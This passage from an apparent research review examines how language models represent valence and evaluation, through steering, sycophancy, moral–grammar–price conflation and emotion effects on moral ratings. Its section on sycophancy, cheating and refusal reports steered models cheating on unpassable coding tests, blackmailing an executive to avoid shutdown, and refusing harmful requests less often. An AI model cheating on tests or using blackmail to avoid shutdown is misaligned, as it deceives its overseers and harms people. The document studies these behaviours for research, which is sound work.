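Steering's effect on the choice was the log of the steered zone's probability minus the log of the other zone's, minus the same figure for an unsteered run. If steering moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 73–27, the effect is about 1. Both runs used the same text, so any difference had to come from the saved vectors.

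Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made it favour the other one, with larger effects at higher doses. This held clearly in five of seven open models, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Berg and Kaiser ran several checks:

- Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.
- Directions for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow had smaller effects than valence in the five models.
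- Asking which zone to avoid, instead of which to continue in, reversed the effect.
- Most models could still repeat an earlier passage word for word, so the steering had not simply damaged their memory of the text. Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B did noticeably worse at high doses.

The checks make it unlikely that a general disturbance explains the effect. They don't separate pleasantness from other kinds of good, because none of the comparison directions was evaluative. The emotions in the passages are less morally loaded than hostility, but one of the positive passages describes code that compiles on the first try, which involves success as well as pleasure.

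To test whether the model was acting on a record of its own supposed feelings, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the conversations so that someone called Maya visited the zones. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering its own (0.99 to 1.08 times). In conversations where both Maya and the model visited, the steering also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, would choose, though Sam had never been to either zone. The model seems to have marked the place itself as good or bad, which is closer to a general evaluation than to a memory of enjoying something.

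The effect also depended on training. Berg and Kaiser compared four stages of OLMo-2-32B, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after the model had learned to imitate example answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Yet the valence directions from the four stages were almost identical, with cosines close to 1. Preference training had made the model's choices depend more on a direction that it barely changed, which would be easy to overlook when measuring variance.

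Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model learns during training on approval that positive representations go with preferred outputs. If so, a direction that already represented valence now also represents approval. This is the most plausible reading of the steering results so far, although the evidence about training comes from a single family of models.

In a last experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to clear an unexplained "adjustment" to its internals. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. It rarely chose to add positive steering, doing so in 13.5% of conversations after positive steering and 10% after none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least in this model, avoiding the negative end therefore did not go along with seeking the positive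 end. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies this behaviour.

### Sycophancy, cheating and refusal

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

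In one example, a user believes their paintings predict the future. Claude's normal reply politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the idea. With the "loving" direction added at a strength of 0.1, Claude called the paintings "a profound gift". With "loving" at −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual. With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. Adding "loving" made the answer warmer but less truthful. If that direction stood for goodness in general, adding it should have made the answer more accurate as well as kinder.

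Steering also had a large effect on cheating. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they raised the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70%. Raising "calm" over the same range lowered it from about 65% to 10%.

In another test, the model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72% of runs when steered toward "desperate" at strength 0.05, and in 66% when steered away from "calm" at the same strength. Reversing the direction for either emotion reduced the rate to zero. Valence alone can't explain this, because steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering away from "nervous", an unpleasant emotion, made blackmail more common, and the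 model expressed fewer moral doubts.

Arousal could partly explain this, since desperation is agitated and sadness usually isn't. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steered valence and arousal separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the valence axis controlled tone well. On 130 emotionally neutral prompts, it moved replies by up to 0.75 points in the positive direction and 0.73 in the negative on a five-point valence scale. Its effects on sycophancy were much less regular.

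Sycophancy here is the share of multiple-choice answers that matched an opinion the user had stated. On political questions, negative valence steering at 0.30 cut this share from 78% to 47%. On questions about language technology, the share started at 97% and fell to 91% with negative steering and 85% with positive steering. Arousal had a more consistent effect. On the political questions, lowering arousal reduced the share to 61% and raising it increased the share to 84%.

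This conflicts with the Claude results, where "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The tests were quite different, since one had the model pick an option from a list and the other had it reply to someone with an implausible belief. "Calm" is also pleasant, and its valence may have affected sycophancy more than its arousal did. Either way, we can't assume that the same emotional direction will make every model more sycophantic.

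Arousal steering also changed how often models refused. On a set of harmful requests, raising arousal by 0.30 reduced refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%, and lowering it by the same amount increased them to 93.5%. At 0.45, refusals fell to 5%, but between 29% and 71% of outputs under arousal steering at that strength were abnormal text, so the figures at 0.30 are more trustworthy. Negative valence steering at 0.3 raised refusals from 8% to 55% on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, but the effect of valence was again less consistent elsewhere.

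### Whether steering works by making certain words likelier

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* proposes that steering affects refusals through lexical mediation. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie towards the negative, low-arousal side of the space, while words typical of helpful replies, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie towards the positive side. Steering directly changes the probability of these words. Once a reply has begun with "I can't", the model is likely to continue with a refusal.

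Llama began 83.4% of its refusals with "I", compared with 4.6% of its other replies. As arousal increased, a reply became steadily less likely to start with a refusal word.

To test whether the words mattered, the researchers picked 21 tokens that were typical of one kind of reply and rare in the other. They recorded each token's score at the start of the reply and held it there for the rest of the reply. In the unsteered model, this reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%. Holding the scores of 21 random tokens fixed had no effect.

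This shows that refusals depend on the model's control over a few words, but it is weaker evidence about steering. Slightly reducing arousal raised refusals from 86.5% to 90.0% when the words were free to change, and from 26.0% to 44.0% when they were frozen. The effect of steering therefore grew from 3.5 percentage points to 18, partly because refusals had little room to rise from 86.5%. The frozen scores also came from the start of the steered reply, so they still included some of the steering. Even so, the test doesn't show that steering stops working without these words, and the researchers accept that steering may affect other processes, such as planning.

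Lexical mediation, in which steering works by making certain words likelier, also can't easily explain the choice experiments. In Berg and Kaiser's test, the model answered with an arbitrary zone name while steering was off. In the Claude preference test, it answered "A" or "B", and steering applied only to the words describing the activities. Neither kind of answer has a tone that steering could favour. Lexical mediation may account for much of the change in tone and refusals, but choices seem to depend on an evaluation that the model stores and retrieves later.

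### Evidence against a single axis

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* reports that removing the nine-story axis from Qwen3-4B barely affected a retrained sentiment probe. The probe's AUC, its chance of ranking a random positive text above a random negative one, fell from 0.909 to 0.907. This suggests that the model also keeps information about tone outside the axis. Projection onto the axis alone gave an AUC of 0.832 on film reviews.

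The size of the drop suggests that other directions duplicate much of the information in the axis. If the axis had carried information independent of everything else, and the scores followed bell curves, removing it would have lowered the AUC to about 0.82. The other directions may also hold information that the story axis lacks. A film review is mainly about whether a film is well made, and a reviewer can praise a film for being frightening.

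The model may not use a duplicate stored elsewhere. When Tigges and colleagues removed a sentiment direction without retraining anything, accuracy on film reviews fell sharply. Their model and direction differed from those in the retrained-probe test, but the two kinds of test also measure different things. A retrained probe can find any copy of the information, while the model's own later layers have fixed weights and can fail when the copy they rely on is removed.

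Models may also process good and bad news in different layers, which would be another challenge to the single axis. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested this with activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. Each set of prompts had a good, a bad and a neutral version of the same topic, such as being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, or just receiving an email about it. Venkatesh copied hidden states from the good or bad version into the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model became more likely to reply with words such as "congratulations" than words such as "noted" or "sorry".

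In three small Llama and Qwen models, the effect of good news peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, and the effect of bad news peaked at 14% to 27%. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are separate processes rather than two ends of one axis. He also raises the simpler possibility that words like "rejected" are easy to recognise without much context.

However, the early peak for bad news may be an artifact of how Venkatesh ranked the layers. He defines the top layer as the one with the largest patching effect, where the effect is the change in the score. Bad news should lower the score, so its effects should be negative. If he ranked the changes with their signs, a change of −1 in an early layer would rank above a change of −6 in a middle layer, even though patching changed the score less in the early layer.

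The steering results give some reason to doubt the supposed top layer for bad news. The direction taken from that layer had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama. Adding the good-news direction made at least 92% of neutral prompts more positive in each model, and subtracting it made 70% to 84% more negative, as we would expect if good and bad shared an axis at the layer the good-news direction came from.

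The scoring words are also a problem, because most of the "negative" ones, including "okay", "fine" and "received", are neutral. The score therefore mainly separates congratulations from flat acknowledgement. Ranking the layers by the absolute size of the effect and scoring the replies with clearly negative words would be a fairer test of whether the model represents bad news in a separate place.

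## Where models mix moral good with grammar, price and mood

Cho and colleagues looked for value entanglement, in which one kind of good distorts a model's judgment of another. They used a crossed design, which varies two kinds of good independently and shows whether judgments of one follow the other. A steering experiment can't separate the two kinds if its direction combines them.

### Seventeen actions, four versions each

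The test sentences describe 17 actions. Seven are good (such as donating a kidney), three are neutral (such as taking the elevator), and seven are bad (such as selling fake cancer medicine). For the grammar test, each action appears in four versions, with no errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more errors, which gives 68 sentences.

To test price, Cho and colleagues added an irrelevant object to each scene and varied its price over four levels. In one scene, someone spends their retirement savings on clean water for poor villages while wearing Converse, Nike, Golden Goose or Louboutin shoes. In another, a thief steals an elderly patient's medicine from a bag ranging from a JanSport backpack to an alligator briefcase.

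Two separate groups of 67 people rated the grammar sentences, one group for morality and the other for grammaticality. The two sets of average ratings correlated at only 0.05, so the morality of what a sentence described barely affected how grammatical people found it.

The models rated the same sentences in batches of ten, on a scale from −10 to +10. For price, −10 meant close to $0 and +10 meant $1 million or more. The researchers compared these ratings with the logarithm of the retail price, so that a rise from $25 to $250 counts as much as a rise from $250 to $2,500.

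### Which models mixed them

In one of the clearest examples, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored the sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 for grammaticality, although it contains no errors. A sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water scored 9.29. The paper prints that sentence with "saving" instead of "savings", which matches the version with one error. If the model scored that version, it gave the higher score to the sentence with worse grammar.

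The table gives correlations for eight models. A model that represented the kinds of good separately would have values near 0 in both morality columns and near 1 in the other two.

| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with grammaticality | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with true price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
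| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | no significant effect | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the morality of the scene accounts for 53% of the variance in price ratings (0.73²), while the true price accounts for only 9% (0.30²). The model can roughly estimate what the objects cost, since its ratings correlated with the true prices at 0.78 when it rated the objects on their own.

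The larger closed models did much better. Morality had almost no effect on the grammar and price ratings from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemma 3 27B mixed morality with grammar but not detectably with price, while GPT-5.4 nano did the opposite. At least part of the cause must be specific to each pair of judgments, because a general tendency to judge everything as simply good or bad should lead a model that makes one mistake to make the other too.

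The price results have a weaker point of comparison than the grammar results because no one collected human ratings for the price sentences. The morality columns for price use each model's own morality ratings instead. People might also guess that a watch in a story about a kind nurse costs more than the same watch in a story about a crime, especially if they don't know the brand. The prompt could also be confusing because the instruction is to rate "the sentence" in terms of the value of the item in it, so a weaker model might rate the scene rather than the watch.

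### Why the distortion runs one way

Every chat model that Cho and colleagues tested rated morality accurately. The models' ratings correlated with human morality ratings at 0.91 or more, with grammaticality at 0.09 or less, and with price at between -0.05 and 0.05. Many models rated a sentence as less grammatical when it described a bad deed, but bad grammar didn't lower the morality ratings of good deeds.

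This could happen even if the overlap between the two directions is the same both ways. The deeds range from an attack on a crowded venue to donating a kidney, whereas the sentences differ by only a few grammatical errors. Suppose that the moral differences between sentences, m, have a standard deviation of 3, the grammatical differences, g, have a standard deviation of 1, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.3. The scores along the two directions are then

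grammar score = g + 0.3m

morality score = m + 0.3g.

The grammar score looks badly distorted because it correlates with morality (0.67) almost as strongly as with grammar (0.74). The morality score looks nearly perfect, with a correlation above 0.99 with morality and only 0.10 with grammar. The difference in morality is larger than the difference in grammar, so it affects the grammar score much more than grammar affects the morality score.

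If this explanation is right, the distortion should reverse when the moral differences are slight and the grammatical ones are extreme. Researchers could test this with sentences about white lies and small favours, some garbled enough to be hard to read. If morality ratings stayed accurate, the asymmetry would reflect something about moral judgment itself and not just the choice of sentences.

### Morality, grammar and price in the hidden states

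Cho and colleagues also looked for this mixing inside three open models. For each kind of good, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 48 contrasting pairs. One grammar pair was "I go to the store" and "I goes to the store", and one price pair was a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. They then scored the test sentences along each direction, using the hidden state at the last token.

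In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the morality and grammar scores peaked at 0.75, at layer 21 of 28. At that layer, the morality of the deed explained more of the variance in the grammar scores than the number of errors did, while errors had no significant effect on the morality scores. At the last layer, errors did affect the morality scores, but the deed explained more than 13 times as much of the variance as errors did. The calculation above predicts this pattern, in which the overlap runs both ways but only the grammar scores are visibly distorted.

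One appendix lists the ungrammatical sentences as the positive examples for the grammar direction. This is probably a labelling error, because the main text uses the grammatical sentences as the positive examples. If the appendix is correct, the correlations between morality and grammar in the hidden states would have the opposite sign.

In early layers, good deeds tended to have higher price scores, with correlations of 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.33 in Mistral Small 24B and 0.25 in Gemma 2 9B. The relationship reversed in the middle layers, with correlations of −0.80 at layer 17 in Qwen2.5 7B, −0.56 at layer 20 in Mistral Small and −0.47 at layer 23 in Gemma 2. In their answers, however, the same models rated objects as more expensive when they appeared next to good deeds.

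One possible reason is that the price direction may partly separate luxury from modesty. The expensive examples used to build it include a private island, a superyacht and a Beverly Hills mansion, and the cheap ones include a camping tent and a paper airplane. Most of the good deeds involve sacrifice or giving something away, so they might fall at the modest end. Cho and colleagues didn't test this, and readers can't use the layer-by-layer statistics for price to investigate it, because the appendix repeats the grammar figures in their place.

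Whatever their cause, the negative correlations rule out a simple account in which price and morality both partly align with a single good–bad direction. They also show that correlations between scores don't reliably predict the model's answers. The later layers may not use this direction to judge price. We also can't tell from the scores whether the same attention heads produce both judgments.

Cho and colleagues couldn't examine the hidden states of closed models, so they used embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector for search and comparison. They built directions from phrases such as "ethical" and "unethical", or "well written" and "poorly written". In OpenAI's embedding model, the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.58 with each other, but only 0.04 with a control direction for physical movement. Scores along the grammar direction followed human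 morality ratings (0.68) far more closely than human grammar ratings (0.14).

This is weak evidence about OpenAI's chat models. An embedding model should give similar vectors to two sentences with the same meaning, even if one contains mistakes, so it probably discards most information about grammar. The "grammar" direction may have correlated with morality because the vectors contained little information about grammar. The same model barely mixed morality with price, with a correlation of −0.06.

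### Predictability, model size and post-training

Models might rate grammar by how predictable a sentence is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so grammatical errors raise it, and descriptions of shocking deeds might raise it too. To rule out predictability as the reason grammar and morality ratings are linked, Cho and colleagues calculated the correlation between them with perplexity held constant. They report a correlation of 0.0491 with a p-value below 0.001, but these can't both be right, because with 68 sentences a correlation must reach about 0.39 to be that significant.

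The paper's other figures allow a check. The two ratings correlated with each other at 0.46, and with perplexity at −0.149 and −0.589. The correlation with perplexity held constant is therefore

[0.46 − (−0.149)(−0.589)] / √[(1 − 0.149²)(1 − 0.589²)] = 0.372 / 0.799 ≈ 0.47.

The printed number, 0.0491, is probably 0.491 with an extra zero. Both 0.47 and 0.491 are larger than the original 0.46, so perplexity doesn't explain the mixing. If 0.0491 were correct, perplexity would explain nearly all of the mixing.

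Size explains only part of the difference between small open models and large closed ones. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters removed most of the price distortion but barely changed the grammar distortion (0.41 at 4 billion, 0.40 at 27 billion). Qwen3 235B still mixed morality with price (0.53), while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B kept them separate.

GPT-OSS models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help them ignore the deed and focus on the object. But this can't be the only way to avoid the problem, because GPT-4o mini doesn't reason first and its correlations with morality were just 0.12 for grammar and 0.00 for price.

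Base models already show this overlap, though post-training may also contribute to it, because graders often reward an answer without recording in what way it is good. Base models are bad at using rating scales, so Cho and colleagues compared only their hidden states. Morality scores correlated significantly with grammar and price scores in the base versions of all three open models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations in the most relevant middle layers were statistically indistinguishable before and after post-training.

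Post-training changed the correlations in the other two models. In some middle layers of Mistral Small, the correlations in the base and post-trained versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so a gap larger than 1 means they had opposite signs. Training on ordinary text is enough to produce the overlap, but post-training can change it drastically. The comparison can't show whether base models would also make mistaken judgments.

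### Reversing the morality direction

To test for a causal effect, Cho and colleagues changed the hidden states along the morality direction, one layer at a time, while the model rated the sentences. Removing the direction brought grammar ratings closer to human ratings. Subtracting it twice, which reverses a sentence's moral score, also did this, with more consistent results overall. In Qwen2.5 7B, this reversal raised the correlation between price ratings and true prices from 0.20 to 0.55. The other two open models showed a similar pattern.

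The starting value of 0.20 is lower than the 0.30 in the table because it comes from separate runs, each with a random sample of 34 sentences. The 0.55 comes from the best layer, so the typical improvement was smaller. Even 0.55 is well below the 0.78 the model reached when it rated the objects on their own.

As a control, the researchers had the model rate the sizes of animals. They counted a change as significant only if it was larger than the change in the animal ratings, so a general disruption of the model's ratings is unlikely to explain the improvement.

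It is surprising that reversal worked more consistently than removal. Suppose that the true price and the morality of the scene each have a standard deviation of 1, don't correlate, and combine to give

price rating = price + 4 × morality.

This rating correlates with the true price at 1/√17 = 0.24. If all the moral influence passes through the morality direction, removing that direction leaves only the price, and the correlation rises to 1. Reversing the direction gives price − 4 × morality, which is just as distorted as before. But if only half of the influence passes through the direction, reversing that half cancels the other half:

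| Influence through the direction | No change | Direction removed | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Half of it | 0.24 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The actual results look more like the second row, where both interventions help. Other evidence also suggests that much of the moral information lies outside the direction. When Cho and colleagues intervened on the direction in the middle layers, the correlation between Qwen's moral judgments and human ratings of 464 other scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.68. If the direction had carried all the moral information, removing it would have reduced the correlation to about zero, and reversing it would have made the correlation negative.

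Real models aren't this simple, and the effect of an intervention can depend on its size. Still, the example shows that an improvement after reversal can come from adding an opposite error of about the right size, rather than from finding and removing the source of the original error.

Cho and colleagues describe the conflation as "repaired", but the repair made moral judgments less accurate. The repair could be useful in a system that only checks grammar or estimates prices, but an assistant that also has to judge right from wrong would need a more selective correction.

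Intervening on the other two directions gave less consistent results. Reversing the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse, as expected, and brought morality ratings closer to human ones in some layers. Reversing the price direction had no consistent effect on price ratings, possibly because they were already too inaccurate to get much worse.

The researchers suggest that the overlap between kinds of good may also help explain why training a model on one form of bad behaviour can lead to others, but they haven't tested this.

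### Whether the distortion is moral

The design separates morality from grammar and price, but the good and bad deeds also differ in pleasantness, sentiment and approval. The distortion in the grammar ratings could therefore come from valence in general rather than from moral rightness.

Sentences about bad luck would help to separate unpleasantness from wrongdoing. "Lightning destroyed my house" is as grammatical as the sentence about the abandoned children, and it describes something terrible that is no one's fault. If a model also gave it a low grammar score, unpleasantness would be enough to cause the distortion. If only wrongdoing lowered the score, the cause would be more specifically moral.

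An older result suggests that moral value is hard to separate from hedonic value, which is how pleasant or personally rewarding something is. Leshinskaya and Chakroff (2023), in *Value as Semantic Embedding*, looked for both in vectors from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They could distinguish each from an unrelated control property, but not cleanly from the other. "Winning the lottery" received a high moral value and "losing my wallet" a low one, although neither is a moral achievement or failure.

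Those scores came from the positions of phrases in an embedding, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 would have called a lottery winner virtuous if asked. In the later study, GPT-3.5's morality ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.97, but that study contained no cases like the lottery or the wallet, in which something is pleasant or unpleasant without being right or wrong.

### How an added emotion changes moral judgments

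Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, directly tested whether mood affects moral judgment. They took 4,678 situations on which opinion is divided from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used GPT-5.1 to produce two versions of each, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion. A parent who has cut off a teenager's internet access might do so "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other, with no reason given for the emotion.

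Seven models rated all three versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The second and third columns of the table show how much the average rating changed from that of the version without an emotion.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Orderings reversed (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
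| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

The last column comes from a second test, which used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. The claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A reversal means adding an emotion changed which pair had the higher average rating. Negative emotions caused a reversal in 20% of groups for Llama 3.1 8B, the highest rate in the study.

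Both effects were generally smaller in more capable models. But the reversals include changes from the wrong order to the right one, and some would probably happen after any change in wording. Counting the reversals after adding a neutral phrase such as "On Tuesday" would show how many.

The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect. The prompt included all three versions and an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", which suggests that the ratings should change. Asking about each version in a separate conversation, without mentioning emotions in the instructions, would better test whether mood itself affects the ratings.

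### Whether people do the same

Four people rated the acceptability of 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Negative emotions slightly raised the average, and Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' systematic bias.

Four people are too few to establish this. With negative emotions, their averages changed by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from −0.50 to +0.99. Only the two smallest models fall outside that range, Llama 3.1 8B by just 0.02. The evidence is better for positive emotions, where the interval runs from −0.17 to +0.57 and four of the seven models are above it, so the smaller models seem to give more credit for positive emotions than people do.

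### Remorse and relief

Two emotions went against the overall pattern. Remorse is unpleasant, but it made actions more acceptable to all four human raters and most models. Relief, though pleasant, often made actions less acceptable. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the person recognises they did wrong, while relief implies the person expected something bad to happen.

The general effect of valence is clearer when the two exceptions, remorse and relief, are excluded. Excluding remorse changes the average effect of negative emotions in Qwen3 30B from +0.15 to −0.38, and negative emotions then lower acceptability in all seven models. Excluding relief makes the effect of positive emotions slightly larger in every model except Gemini 3 Flash, where a small negative effect disappears. Valence therefore explains much of the pattern, but models also respond to what each emotion implies about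 the person.

Some of the shifts are reasonable because moral rightness depends partly on intentions. Saim and Jiang intended the emotions to be unrelated to the deed, but one of their templates begins "Out of", which presents the emotion as a motive. A judge should care whether someone acted out of compassion or disgust. Compassion raised acceptability more than any other positive emotion, which could reflect its moral meaning as much as its pleasantness.

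A cleaner test would give the emotion to a bystander, much as Cho and colleagues put the expensive watch on someone else's wrist. Mentioning a sad stranger on a passing bus, for example, would add negative tone without revealing anything about the person who acted. If the rating still fell, mood would be affecting the model's moral judgment.

Results can depend heavily on which kinds of good a test compares. Morality affected GPT-OSS 20B's grammar and price ratings almost as little as it affected those of the best closed models, but adding an emotion reversed 14% to 16% of its orderings in the test of what people deserve. Compassion lowered its ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.48 points and remorse raised them by 1.70, so its errors didn't simply follow valence.

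## Whether models judge morality with separate machinery

If a model judged morals, manners and prices with the same internal parts, one judgment could distort another. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have a separate capacity for judging morality or use a general one for judging conduct. In a language model, researchers can find the parts that affect a moral answer and test whether those parts also affect other answers.

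### Three explanations for a "moral" component

A model might complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes this answer could be responding to any of three things:

- moral content, in this case theft and the life of a child
- any judgment of good and bad, including judgments of manners or taste
- the word "morally"

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested these explanations on 14 models: seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. Each test item was a pair of short phrases, one describing something good and the other something bad, that differed by one to three tokens.

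| Standard | Better version | Change for the worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding |
| Aesthetics | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting |
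| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers had in mind. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended type of standard. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about the other four norms and 40 descriptive. Annotators also rated how much each difference was a moral matter, from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

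Each phrase came after two example sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad. The prompt then ended in either "is morally" or just "is". The model's score for a phrase was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".

The three explanations predict different results. If a component responds to moral content, it should matter more for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms, whether or not the prompt contains the word "morally". If it is used for every judgment, it should matter equally for both kinds of pairs. If it responds to the word "morally", it should matter only when the prompt contains that word.

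### The same heads for morals and manners

The components were attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure a head's effect, Liga and colleagues replaced its output on the worse version of a phrase with its output on the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. They first tested an older set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones. In each model, they picked the ten heads whose effects on moral pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive pairs.

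In this first search, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the descriptive pairs. But the descriptive prompts also ended in different phrases, such as "is typically", and had different answer words, so the larger effects can't be attributed to moral content alone. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the average effect across all heads was nearly the same for both.

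To allow for such overall differences, they divided each head's effect by the total for all heads:

share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effect of each head|.

Suppose the effects of ten heads add up to 0.6 out of a total of 3.0 on a moral pair, and 0.4 out of 2.0 on an etiquette pair. The heads have a larger effect on the moral pair, but their share of the total is 20% on both pairs, so the ratio of the shares is 1.

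On the new pairs, the ten heads' share for moral pairs was 1.00 times their share for other norms with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 times without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that Liga and colleagues had decided beforehand would mean no meaningful preference for moral content. The heads also don't depend on the word "morally", because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

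The search might have picked the wrong heads, so Liga and colleagues also chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04. Heads chosen the same way for the other norms favoured those norms by 1.01. Choosing heads using one kind of pair should produce a small preference for that kind, and the moral heads' preference was barely larger than that of the other heads.

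The heads don't seem to specialise in norms of any kind. Their share was about a fifth larger for the non-moral norms than for the descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were about things rather than people. The researchers added 58 descriptive pairs about people that don't involve judging anyone's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the norms. With it, their share was about halfway between those for the norms and the pairs about things. The heads therefore respond to something close to valence, since winning a raffle is good without being right, polite or wise.

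### How much the models need these heads

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models depend on the ten heads by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. With "morally" in the prompt, this removed a median of 23% of the score difference between the better and worse versions of moral pairs, and 28% for pairs about other norms. Replacing the outputs of ten random heads the same way removed about 1%.

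They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark by other researchers. One acceptable scenario is "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people". Removing the heads reduced the average difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The heads therefore matter for moral text outside the original study, but this test doesn't show that they also matter for non-moral text, because every ETHICS scenario involves a moral judgment.

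Removing the heads mostly weakened the models' verdicts without making them wrong. With "morally" in the prompt, the AUC for telling acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance.

In all of these tests, the model expressed its verdict in the same evaluative words, so the shared heads might help produce words like "good" and "wrong" rather than contribute to the judgment itself. To check, Liga and colleagues had the model choose between the two versions of each pair, labeled A and B. Removing the ten heads reduced the preference for the better moral option by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. But removing them had a larger effect than removing any of the 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models.

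In two of those six, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, removing the heads also left the model unable to tell which option contained a given word, so the damage wasn't specific to evaluation. The evidence for shared machinery is therefore much stronger when models give verdicts in evaluative words than when they choose between options.

Sharing heads also doesn't mean a model works out every verdict in the same way. The heads might only pass on results that earlier components computed differently for different standards. Judging that mocking a child is cruel takes different knowledge from judging that a surprising statistic needs checking. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell exactly what the heads compute.

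Moral pairs and pairs about other norms did overlap in individual neurons, the units of the other main part of each layer. In late layers, the average change in each neuron from the good to the bad version was correlated across the two kinds of pairs, at 0.70 to 0.94. But the model may have computed its judgment before those layers, so this overlap doesn't show how the earlier layers work.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

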